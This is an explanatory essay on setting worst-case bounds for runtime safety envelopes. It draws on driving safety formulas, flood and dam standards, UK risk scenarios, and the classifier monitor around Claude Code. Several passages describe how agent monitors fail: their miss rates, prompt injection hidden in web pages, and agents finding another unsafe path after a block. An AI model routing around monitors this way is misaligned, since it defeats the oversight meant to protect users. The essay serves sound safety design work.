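# Setting worst-case bounds for AI runtime safety envelopes

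## How a runtime safety envelope depends on an assumed worst case

A runtime safety envelope is the set of states or actions that a monitor allows an AI system while the system is running. Engineers use one when they cannot prove that the system will behave safely, as is usually the case with anything built around a large neural network. They leave the complicated system unchanged and add a simpler mechanism that checks what the system is about to do and takes over when it comes too close to a limit. Control engineers call this mechanism a safety filter, and developers of chatbots and software agents call it a guardrail.

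Every envelope depends on an assumption about what other people will do. An automated car's following distance is safe only if the car ahead brakes no harder than an assumed rate. A monitor on a software agent can stop an attacker only if the attacker lacks certain kinds of access. The *bound* is the most extreme human or adversarial behavior that the designers want the envelope to withstand, and a *breach* occurs when real behavior exceeds it. Choosing the bound is a separate job from building the monitor, and it requires a claim about events rarer than almost any in the available records. Flood, structural and nuclear engineers have made such claims for decades, with mixed results.

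### Monitor, limit and fallback

For example, an automated car following another car on a motorway may have a monitor that measures the gap and both speeds many times a second. The limit is the smallest gap that is safe at those speeds. When the gap shrinks to the limit, the car brakes. Braking is its *fallback*, the safe action that the designers have reserved for this situation.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, fits these parts into the "simplex architecture", an older design from control engineering. An advanced controller does the ordinary driving and optimizes comfort, progress and fuel use. A much simpler baseline controller carries out the fallback. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the car nears the limit and switches back once there is room again. A safety proof has to cover only the decision module and the baseline controller, even if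 the advanced controller is opaque.

Software agents have the same parts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an envelope around Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which runs commands and edits files for its users. The monitor is a second language model that classifies each potentially harmful action before it runs. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip this check. The limit is a list of more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion or disabling logs, with some exceptions and a test of whether the user authorized the action. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and calls a human, or ends the process if no human is present. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in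 Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode since 14 August 2026.

The bound is harder to see here than on the road. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and everything the agent has read, so that planted text cannot sway the decision. In effect, the design assumes an attacker who can hide instructions in a web page or a file but cannot write the user's messages.

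Fallbacks need as much scrutiny as limits. Language models usually fall back on refusing to act, which is often a bad choice. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrails on simulated driving and on a shopping agent that had to bring an overfull cart under $50 before checkout. In the driving tests, a guardrail that could only stop the agent had the lowest failure rate because it ended the simulation before the crash, which is impossible with a real car at speed. The shopping agent would go over budget if it did nothing.

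### What the guarantee covers

The envelope guarantees that the harm will not happen provided that other people stay within the bound and the monitor and the fallback work as specified. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) states the driving version as a lemma that a car will not collide if it starts its prescribed response while the safety condition is true. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on agent guardrails, similarly uses the word "certified" only for safety relative to stated assumptions and expressly excludes "universal semantic safety".

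The risk that remains therefore has two sources. Over one hour of driving, or any other unit,

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{breach}) + P(\text{harm without a breach}).$$

The probability of a breach depends on how people behave and where the designers set the bound. Harm can also occur without a breach, and the probability of that depends on the quality of the engineering, wherever the bound is set. Widening a bound to withstand a one-in-a-billion event therefore adds little safety if the monitor fails one time in a thousand.

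*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives examples of both a breach of the bound and a failure inside it. The bound is breached when a boulder falls onto the road and stops the car ahead faster than its brakes could. The failure is inside the bound when the following car's own brakes overheat, or get wet in a puddle, and deliver less than the designers assumed. Hasuo's introduction deliberately leaves out the case of a comet striking the car ahead. A comet and a boulder have much the same effect on that car, so the justification for leaving out the comet but worrying about the boulder is how often each occurs.

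A safety envelope can also fail inside its bound because of a gap in the mathematics. Koopman and colleagues noticed that a well-known formula for safe following distance compares only where the two cars stop. If the following car has better brakes, a distance that satisfies the formula can still let the cars collide partway through braking, even though the follower's calculated stopping point is behind the leader's.

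For software agents, failures inside the bound are common enough to measure. In driving tests by Pandya and colleagues, the monitor correctly flagged only 56 percent of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that found another unsafe path after a monitor blocked the direct one, so blocking single actions did not make the whole task safe. The human who serves as the last fallback may be a weak one too. Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into the permission prompts of 1,053 paid testers, who blocked it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. A person the software calls in after repeated refusals may well be more alert than a tester clicking through routine prompts, but the study did not test this.

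### The safe following distance

The clearest worked example of a bound comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), under which an automated car should never cause an accident. Their simplest case has two cars in a single lane. In the worst case the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the bound allows. The rear car speeds up until it reacts, and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

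$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right)$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- $\rho$ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake;
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the hardest the rear car may accelerate during that delay;
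- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least braking that the rear car applies afterwards;
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking that the designers assume of the front car. This is the bound.

The standalone $\rho$ and $\rho^2$ terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The next term is the distance it then needs to stop. The last term is the distance the front car travels while stopping, which the rear car can use as well. Because the rear car brakes more gently than the front car, once their speeds are equal the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so checking those two moments is enough for the proof.

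Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 15.25 m and reaches 31 m/s before it starts braking, then needs another 120.1 m to stop, for a total of 135.4 m. A front car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 56.3 m, so the required gap is 79.1 m. The table repeats the calculation for other bounds and shows what would happen if the front car actually braked at 10 m/s².

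| Assumed front-car braking | Required gap | Gap in seconds | Speed of impact if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 60.4 m | 2.0 | 15.5 m/s (56 km/h) |
| 8 m/s² | 79.1 m | 2.6 | 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) |
| 10 m/s² | 90.4 m | 3.0 | no impact |

The rows of the table differ only in the assumption about the front car's braking, which changes the result by 30 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake, and they argue that regulators should set the value. Koopman and colleagues note that most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but they doubt that this holds for every car on public roads, since owners fit better tires and brakes. Even the bottom row of the table does not assume the hardest braking physically possible.

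This line of work began with RSS, but RSS is not the current standard. Researchers still extend it, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) does, and its ideas informed the drafting of IEEE 2846, a standard on what automated vehicles may assume about other road users. Fixed parameters, however, have lost favor. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLM-CASE* that values cautious enough for ice severely restrict a car on dry asphalt, while values tuned for asphalt are unsafe on ice. In their simulated system, a vision-language model classifies the road surface and visibility from a camera image every two seconds, and the system adjusts the envelope to match. Koopman and colleagues had already proposed dividing driving conditions into many small regions, each with its own worst case. Both schemes make the car more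 usable, but they still depend on an assumed worst case, and they can also fail in a new way, by picking the wrong set of conditions.

### What a narrow bound and a wide bound cost

A bound that is too narrow permits harm. The car that keeps 60 m because its designers assumed braking of 6 m/s² can run into a stationary car at 56 km/h. The impact is that fast only if every other assumed quantity is also at its worst-case value. If the rear car's brakes delivered 5.4 m/s² instead of 4, it would stop in time. Breaching one assumption therefore does not always cause an accident, because slack in another can compensate. The proof does not account for that slack, so designers who want to rely on it have to estimate it separately.

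A bound that is too wide makes the system a nuisance, and eventually useless. Traffic models usually put the gap that drivers want at 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, according to *Quantum Annealing for Realistic Traffic Flow Optimization* (2025), which also cites the two-second rule. Under the 6 m/s² bound, the car keeps a gap similar to that of other drivers. Under the 10 m/s² bound, it leaves a three-second gap, which other drivers will tend to fill, forcing it to drop back again. If every car in a lane were 5 m long and kept the required gap, the lane would carry about 1,650 cars an hour under the 6 m/s² bound and about 1,130 under the 10 m/s² bound. With no bound, the gap is 135 m and the flow falls to about 770 cars an hour, because each car must treat the one ahead as already stopped.

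Bad roads greatly increase the following distance a car needs. Koopman and colleagues calculated this distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s. A car with good brakes needs about 40 m if the front car brakes at up to 1 g. A car on ice needs 727 m if the front car has grip and no upper limit is assumed for its braking. Requiring 727 m everywhere would be safe, but no one would accept it on a dry summer day.

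An assumption about pedestrians that was too narrow and a measure to prevent needless braking both played a part in a fatal crash in March 2018. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it never predicted her path correctly. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for a full second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The human operator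 was the fallback during that second, but she received no alert when it began and had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing one.

A cautious procedure caused trouble in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and Waymo's robotaxis had to cross thousands of junctions with dead traffic lights. The cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before moving. This procedure had worked in smaller outages, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that this time the requests spiked, creating a backlog and delays that added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) relays local reports of stopped cars blocking intersections. Waymo suspended the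 service until the next evening.

Designers of monitors for software agents face a similar trade-off when they set the threshold for blocking. The first stage of the Claude Code classifier, which Anthropic tuned for caution, blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. The test set held only 52 real dangerous actions, so the miss rates are rough, but the direction of the trade-off is clear enough.

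### Measuring how rare a breach is

Koopman and colleagues write that calling a limit a worst case when it is only probably true "simply buries the problem". They also decline to run probability distributions through the RSS formula, since that would give up much of the benefit of a proof. Designers can respect both points by keeping the theorem conditional and publishing, next to it, an estimate of how often its condition fails. This requires defining a few terms.

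*Exposure* is the number of occasions for a breach, counted in encounters, hours, queries or attempts. The *exceedance probability* of a level is the chance that a quantity goes above that level in one unit of exposure. Suppose the car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s² in one of every 100,000 encounters. The exceedance probability of 8 m/s² is then 0.00001 per encounter.

A *quantile* expresses the same fact starting from the probability. Braking stays at or below 8 m/s² in 99.999 percent of encounters, so 8 m/s² is the 99.999 percent quantile. The *tail* is the part of the distribution containing the rarest and most extreme values, here the few encounters with the hardest braking. Bounds nearly always lie in the tail, where there is the least data.

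The *return period* is the reciprocal of the exceedance probability, here 100,000 encounters, and the matching level of 8 m/s² is the *return level*. Flood engineers count in years, so a river height with a 1 percent chance of being topped in any year has a return period of 100 years. Breaches do not come at regular intervals, despite the name, and two can occur in one week. If occasions are independent and conditions do not change, the chance of at least one breach within one return period is about 63 percent.

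How often a bound is breached depends on exposure as well as on the return period. A car that has 50 encounters a day would meet an event with a return period of 100,000 encounters about once in five and a half years. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, with the same bound and the same drivers around them, would meet one about every two days. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving and suggest that society will want one in a billion from machines, a return period of a billion hours. Their target is for fatal accidents, so it cannot serve directly as a target for breaches, many of which will hurt nobody.

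An average also doesn't show how events cluster in time. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on a single Saturday, and an hourly rate averaged over years of driving would not have shown that so many would come at once.

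## What "reasonable worst case" means and how rare a breach should be

People use "worst case" to mean at least three things: a physical maximum, which is impossible to exceed; the worst scenario that a group of experts finds plausible; or a level that events exceed with a stated probability, such as once in 10,000 years. Anyone setting a bound for a safety envelope should know which of these the number represents, because people often call a level a maximum when it is a judgment. Any level below a true maximum has some probability of being exceeded, whether or not anyone has estimated it.

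### Probable maximum precipitation

For more than 75 years, US engineers have designed large dams and nuclear power plants to withstand the flood from "probable maximum precipitation" (PMP). The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and climate agency, has defined PMP as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given area, duration, place and time of year. If engineers could determine that depth and build for it, nobody would have to decide how many dam failures are acceptable.

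Meteorologists estimate PMP from a catalog of extreme storms. They decide which of those storms could have struck the area that drains into the dam and move them there on paper, which is called storm transposition. They then multiply each storm's rainfall by the ratio of the most water vapor the air there can hold to the amount the air held during the storm. If a storm dropped 500 mm of rain from air containing 50 mm of water, and the maximum is 60 mm, the adjusted rainfall is 600 mm. In mountains, they apply another factor for the terrain.

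The US National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found weaknesses at every step of PMP estimation. Transposition depends on judgment, and estimates for much of the eastern United States hinge on how far practitioners are willing to move a single storm, which hit Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942. The record of 780 mm in 4.5 hours comes from rain collected in a mason jar. Neither models nor observations support the assumption that rainfall rises in proportion to water vapor, though the Academies accept the multiplier based on it as a plausible engineering safety factor. They also found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound. Storms have exceeded PMP estimates.

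The Academies put the yearly chance of rainfall exceeding current PMP estimates very roughly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. This thousandfold range probably reflects both real differences in protection between sites and uncertainty about how much protection each site has. The Academies recommend redefining PMP as a depth with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period, so that the estimate can change as the climate does.

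The replacement will take years. In *Project Updates* (2026), NOAA expects the first of its long, high-resolution climate simulations to finish by early to mid 2027. The whole effort was due to run until 2030, but its funding was due to end in September 2026, and NOAA did not know what would replace that funding. Meanwhile, Holman, Verdin and Keeney (2026) note in *Research to Develop Guidance on Extreme Precipitation Frequency Estimates in Orographic Regions* that many engineering projects still use PMP to check whether a facility is safe from floods. The National Academies themselves call it a successful standard. A badly founded maximum can protect people well if it is high enough, but its users cannot tell how much margin they have or how much they could safely give up.

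A committee that the Dutch government appointed in 1940 had already concluded that sea floods have no absolute upper limit. The mathematician van Dantzig (1956) explained in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* that this meant no practical limit, since a limit of 40 meters would be no more useful than an infinite one.

His remark is a good test for AI envelopes. Tire grip limits how hard the car ahead can brake, and that limit is close enough to ordinary hard braking that a designer can consider building for it. A chatbot's model also accepts only so many words at once, but the number of possible messages is so vast that this limit, like the 40-meter one, is too extreme to design for. Designers can sometimes create a useful maximum themselves. For example, a service that closes an account after 100 refused requests caps the refusals per account, though an attacker may open more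 accounts.

### The worst scenario that experts find plausible

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, from heatwaves to attacks on satellites. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Panels from industry, local services, charities and universities challenge the drafts.

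Officials then score the scenario's likelihood from 1 to 5. The lowest score means a chance below 0.2 percent and the highest a chance above 25 percent. This is the chance that the scenario will occur within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyberattacks, because those threats can change much faster. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), which describes an earlier edition, explains that analysts combine an attacker's intent and capability with the target's vulnerability to produce one percentage.

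The method therefore attaches probabilities only after the experts have chosen the scenario, rather than starting with a tolerable probability and looking for the matching level. The scenario's severity depends on what the experts consider "highly unlikely", which can differ between risks.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, criticized how the government had used these scenarios before the pandemic. From 2014 to 2019, the risk assessments included two scenarios for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic that made half the population ill and killed at least 750,000 people. The other was an outbreak of another new disease, which in the 2019 version made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Officials had based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, even though their scientific advisers had warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact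 of anything beyond a similar outbreak. Planners assumed that the influenza scenario could represent every large pandemic, so nobody prepared separately for a different virus spreading on the same scale.

The influenza scenario assumed more deaths than Covid-19 went on to cause in the UK, so its size was not the main problem. According to the Inquiry, planners had accepted the scenario's illness and death as inevitable and had not considered how to stop a disease from spreading. A bound for an AI envelope similarly has to cover the kinds of behavior that might occur as well as how extreme they get. A monitor built to withstand very persistent attackers who hide instructions in web pages may still fail against an ordinary attacker who uses another route.

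It is also easy to mistake the chance of an event for the chance of its reasonable worst case. A 2018 briefing for the incoming health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 percent a year, because the 20th century had seen three, and gave 750,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case. The 3 percent applies to influenza pandemics of any severity. The chance of one that kills 750,000 people must be lower, and the briefing gave no figure for it.

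The Inquiry recommended replacing the single scenario with a range for each risk. It also agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering that likelihood should carry less weight, since it is hard to assess and unlikely events need planning too. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* recounts that Lord Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the Inquiry ministers and officials had acted slowly in early 2020 because they focused on how likely the reasonable worst case was and paid too little attention to what was likely to happen. However, Katharine Hammond, who had run the unit that produced the assessments, said the unit lacked the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios.

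In its response, the UK government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on one scenario and promised to give variations more prominence, but it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for general emergency capabilities. Six months later, the UK government (2025) announced a review of the method and a pilot with the Royal Academy to assess how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios. The 2026 register still uses the reasonable worst case, but it now includes a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, "disease X", with a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent over five years.

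The government's health security agency, UKHSA, was more cautious. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) has separate scenarios for influenza and coronavirus pandemics, but it leaves out disease X because the agency did not consider its method appropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat. That method is much like the register's.

The Inquiry's advice to play down likelihood makes sense for hospitals and stockpiles, which help in many emergencies. It works less well for a safety envelope, because a wider bound makes the system slower or less useful every day, and designers need a rough estimate of how much rarer it makes a breach. They can still follow the advice to consider multiple scenarios by first listing the kinds of behavior and then asking how extreme each could get.

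### A level with a stated probability

Design codes start from a tolerable probability and require engineers to find the level that matches it. The code usually gives the probability per year, but a structure stands for decades. Let $T$ be the return period in years. The chance of getting through one year without a breach is $1 - 1/T$. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through $L$ years in a row is $(1 - 1/T)^L$, so

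$$P(\text{at least one breach in } L \text{ years}) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)^L.$$

A 100-year level therefore has a 26 percent chance of being exceeded in 30 years.

| Return period | Chance in 30 years | Chance in 50 years | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 26% | 39% | 63% |
| 1,000 years | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 years | 0.30% | 0.50% | 1.0% |

Engineers can also work backward from the chance of a breach they will accept. If that chance is $q$ over a lifetime of $L$ years, and $q$ is small, they need a level with a return period of about $L/q$ years. For example, engineers who accept a 1 percent chance of a breach over 50 years need a return period of about 5,000 years.

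The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. If it climbs steadily from 1 to 2 percent over 30 years, the lifetime chance is about 36 percent instead of 26.

In the UK register, a likelihood score of 4 means a chance of 5 to 25 percent within the window. By the same arithmetic, that is 1.0 to 5.6 percent a year for a five-year window and 2.5 to 13 percent a year for a two-year window. A cyberattack, scored over two years, can therefore sit in the same box of the register's chart as a flood, scored over five, even though the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any given year.

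A code can derive its probabilities from the harm it is meant to prevent, as Dutch flood law does. In the Staatsblad's *Wet van 2 november 2016 tot wijziging van de Waterwet* (2016), which amended the Water Act, legislators started from the minimum requirement that nobody's chance of dying in a flood should exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. Each stretch of dike has its own standard. If a flood would kill 1 percent of the people living behind a dike, the probability of flooding there can be at most 1 in 1,000 a year.

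According to the Staatscourant (2022), the government gazette, the dike standards limit the probability of flooding or of the dike failing. This is stricter than limiting the probability of high water, because a dike can also fail when the water is below its design level. Each dike also has a "signal value", which alerts its managers before the dike drops to the legal minimum. A decree that took effect in January 2026 gives dike segment 228 a minimum of 1 in 1,000 a year and a signal value of 1 in 3,000 (Staatscourant, 2025). The operator of an AI envelope could similarly set one breach rate that triggers an investigation and a higher one at which the system has to stop.

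| Standard or scenario | What the probability refers to | Chance per year | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch basic protection | One person dying in a flood | at most 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Dutch dike segment 228, legal minimum | Flooding or failure of the dike | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
| Dutch dike segment 228, signal value | Flooding or failure of the dike | 1 in 3,000 | 1.7% |
| US PMP for dams and nuclear plants | Rain exceeding the design depth | roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million | 0.5% to 0.0005% |
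| UK disease X scenario | A pandemic as bad as the scenario | 1.0% to 5.6% | 40% to 94% |

The table shows how little the words "worst case" convey on their own. The UK's scenario for disease X is at least a hundred times as likely in a given year as the rain that a US nuclear plant has to withstand. The table does not rank these countries by caution, because the rows measure different things.

An envelope's designers can follow the Dutch example and start from a tolerable rate of harm. The harm from breaches is the chance of a breach multiplied by the chance that a breach does harm, so

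$$P(\text{breach}) \le \frac{\text{tolerable harm} - P(\text{harm without a breach})}{P(\text{harm} \mid \text{breach})}.$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggested a figure of one fatal accident per billion hours for automated cars. If the designers reserve half of that for failures inside the bound, and one breach in 1,000 kills someone, they can allow one breach every two million hours. The one-in-1,000 figure needs its own evidence. It also cannot apply to adversaries, because it assumes that whether a breach causes a death is largely luck, as with a hard-braking driver, and an attacker who gets past the bound is trying to do harm.

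Codes also use safety factors. A building code may multiply the wind load for a given return period by a fixed number before the engineer checks the frame. How much this helps depends on the tail of the load's distribution. For Hook of Holland, on the Dutch coast, van Dantzig gives the height of high tide in meters as $h = 2.03 - 0.75 \log_{10} p$, where $p$ is the yearly exceedance probability. Every extra 75 cm makes a flood ten times rarer. The 100-year level is 3.53 m, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives 5.30 m, which has a return period of about 22,500 years.

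With a heavier tail, the same factor lengthens the return period far less. If the exceedance probability fell with the fourth power of the height, multiplying the 100-year level by 1.5 would raise the return period to only about 500 years. A safety factor borrowed from another field therefore doesn't correspond to any particular return period for human or adversarial behavior until someone has fitted a tail to that behavior.

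### Van Dantzig's dike calculation

That leaves the question of what return period to aim for. Van Dantzig worked on it after the flood of 1 February 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands and broke the dikes in 67 places. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes as high as the highest flood on record. The commission planning the new defenses asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be, and van Dantzig treated this as a problem of minimizing cost.

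His simplest version has one area of low-lying land with a dike around it. If the sea rises above the dike, everything inside is lost, and if it does not, nothing is. Raising the dike by $X$ meters costs $I_0 + kX$. The total cost, including future floods, is

$$I_0 + kX + \frac{p_0 e^{-\alpha X}\, V}{r}$$

where

- $I_0$ is the fixed cost of starting work, and $k$ is the cost of each extra meter;
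- $p_0$ is the yearly chance that the sea tops the present dike;
- $\alpha$ measures how quickly floods become rarer with height;
- $V$ is the value of everything behind the dike;
- $r$ is the yearly interest rate, as a decimal.

The top of the fraction is the expected loss per year. Dividing it by the interest rate gives the sum that, if invested today, would cover that loss every year from then on. As the dike rises, construction costs more and flooding costs less. The total is lowest when another centimeter of dike costs exactly as much as it saves, which happens at

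$$X^* = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\alpha\, p_0 V}{r k}, \qquad p^* = \frac{r k}{\alpha V}.$$

Here $p^*$ is the yearly chance of a flood after the work, and it does not depend on $p_0$. A country with poor dikes has to build more than a country with good dikes, but both should end up equally safe if their land is worth the same and dikes cost the same to raise.

Van Dantzig lists a cautious set of values for dikes with a present height of 4.25 m: $p_0 = 0.0038$, $\alpha = 2.6$ per meter, $V$ = 10 billion guilders, $k$ = 42 million guilders per meter and a net interest rate of 2 percent. With these values, the simple formula gives an increase of 1.8 m, which leaves a yearly flood risk of about 1 in 31,000. The logarithm in the formula reduces the effect of errors in the values. For example, doubling $V$ raises the dike by only another 27 cm.

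Van Dantzig's fuller version allows for sinking land, growing wealth and periodic repairs. With the most pessimistic reasonable value for every constant, and $V$ doubled to allow for things without a price, it gives a height of 6.73 m. He thought combining so many worst cases was too pessimistic and settled on roughly 6 m. The designers of an automated car must likewise decide whether to assume that the car ahead brakes at its hardest while their own car's brakes are at their weakest.

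Van Dantzig's solution returns the dike to the same flood probability after each round of work. Eijgenraam later corrected this in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, which showed that in a growing economy the expected yearly loss should stay within a constant range. As the land behind the dike becomes more valuable, the tolerable flood probability has to fall. The same reasoning applies to a software agent that begins with access to one project folder and later gains access to a company's payment system. The breach rate that was acceptable before is now too high, even if attackers have not changed.

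### The same balance for an envelope

In an envelope, the cost of height becomes the cost of unnecessary caution. The terms carry over as follows.

| Term | Dike | Envelope around an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | Extra height | Extra braking assumed of the car ahead |
| $k$ | Cost of another meter | Cost of needless braking and longer gaps |
| $p_0$ | Yearly chance that the sea tops the present dike | Chance per encounter that the car ahead brakes harder than the present bound |
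| $\alpha$ | How quickly floods become rarer with height | How quickly harder braking becomes rarer |
| $V$ | Value of everything behind the dike | Average harm from a breach, counting those that hurt nobody |
| $r$ | Interest rate | Not needed |

The interest rate drops out of the formula because the cost of a wide bound and the risk of a narrow one both recur in every encounter, whereas the Dutch pay for a dike mostly when they build it. If $c$ is the cost per encounter of widening the bound by one unit, the best exceedance probability is $p^* = c/(\alpha V)$.

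For instance, take the bound of 8 m/s² that cars ahead exceed once in 100,000 encounters. Suppose each extra 1 m/s² makes a breach ten times rarer and adds one cent of delay cost per encounter, and that the average breach does $100,000 of harm. The best bound is then about 10.4 m/s², with one breach in 23 million encounters. If each extra 1 m/s² costs ten cents instead, the best bound drops to 9.4 m/s². These prices are invented, and near the limit of tire grip, breaches would become rarer more quickly than the formula assumes. But a company that picks a bound has implicitly chosen prices like these, and writing them down lets others dispute them.

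A similar calculation works for choosing between two monitors. Adding the second stage to the Claude Code classifier prevents needless blocks on 8.1 of every 100 harmless actions but lets through another 10.4 of every 100 dangerous ones. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the stricter first stage alone is the better choice only when a missed dangerous action does at least 7,800 times as much harm as a needless block. Deleting a production database would easily do that much harm, but misplacing a temporary file would not. The 7,800 figure is approximate because the miss rates are rough.

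Fleet size doesn't affect the recommended bound either, because doubling the number of cars doubles both the delay and the harm. With the same bound, if each car has 50 encounters a day, 1,000 cars would have a breach about every 15 months, and a million cars would have two a day. The National Academies reason differently about dams. They point out that if every high-hazard US dam had a yearly failure probability of 1 in 10,000, about two would fail catastrophically each year, which the public would probably not accept. By this reasoning, each dam should be safer when there are more of them.

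Van Dantzig's paper contains a partial answer to this conflict. He observed that loss is not proportional to the area flooded, because beyond some point a country no longer has the resources to recover and the loss jumps. The harm from separate accidents on different roads can reasonably be added up. But a flaw that affects every car or every copy of an agent on the same day is more like flooding half the country, and an average harm per breach badly understates the damage.

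### Converting years into queries

Designers of an AI service can make little use of a return period in years until they know the service's exposure, such as the number of queries it answers each day. If a chatbot answers a billion queries a day, a breach with a probability of one in a billion per query is expected once a day on average.

For the whole service to average one breach per century, the probability per query has to be about 1 in 37 trillion. Even then, the chance of a breach in 30 years is 26 percent, the same as for a 100-year flood. The lowest likelihood band for malicious risks in the UK register is a chance below 0.2 percent in two years. To reach it, the service would need a probability below 1 in 365 trillion per query. Nobody could check such a figure by sampling queries. Such a target is realistic only if other safeguards prevent most breaches from doing harm, so that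 the designers can tolerate many more of them.

Queries may also be the wrong thing to count. Mistakes by ordinary users probably grow in proportion to the number of queries, but attacks depend on how many people are trying and how often, and one person can make thousands of attempts in an afternoon. A method that works once may spread to other attackers, so breaches arrive in bunches. For the same expected number of breaches, bunching leaves more days with none and makes the bad days much worse.

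The lifetime in the formula also needs rethinking. A dike may stand for a century, but a model version may be in service for only a few months, and attackers learn during that time. The UK government's reason for its two-year window applies even more strongly here. A breach target for an AI system should have an expiry date, after which the designers have to estimate the probability again.

### Who should choose the target

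A designer can use statistics to work out how much rarer a breach becomes when the bound moves, but not to decide how much delay a life is worth. Van Dantzig tried several ways to account for deaths in his formula, and none satisfied him. The state's existing spending on preventing deaths varied wildly, with large sums for dangers that caught the public imagination and little for others. He also tried doubling the material losses, which for the 1953 flood comes to nearly a million guilders per death by his own figures, although the paper prints 100,000. Any sum per death that seemed acceptable as a general rule would have barely raised the dikes, which he thought emotionally unacceptable.

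He concluded that the multiplier for lives and other things without a price "requires a decision by the responsible authorities rather than by scientists". He also warned that whoever chooses the uncertain constants already makes part of this decision, perhaps without the authorities noticing. An engineer who picks the most pessimistic of several plausible tails has made a choice about safety and cost, even if it looks purely technical.

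The National Academies likewise call the exceedance probability for probable maximum precipitation (PMP) a "societal question", and want federal and state agencies to set national guidance together with dam safety officials. In the Netherlands, an act of parliament sets the limit of 1 in 100,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also left regulators to decide how hard the car ahead should be assumed to brake.

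The company that runs an AI system also has a conflict of interest. Needless interventions annoy customers and reduce sales, so the company bears most of the harm from them. Much of the harm from a breach falls on other people, such as a pedestrian or someone whose data an agent leaks. A company that minimizes only its own losses will therefore choose a narrower bound than one that counts everybody's. Developers of software agents mostly set their own thresholds today, as Anthropic did for Claude Code.

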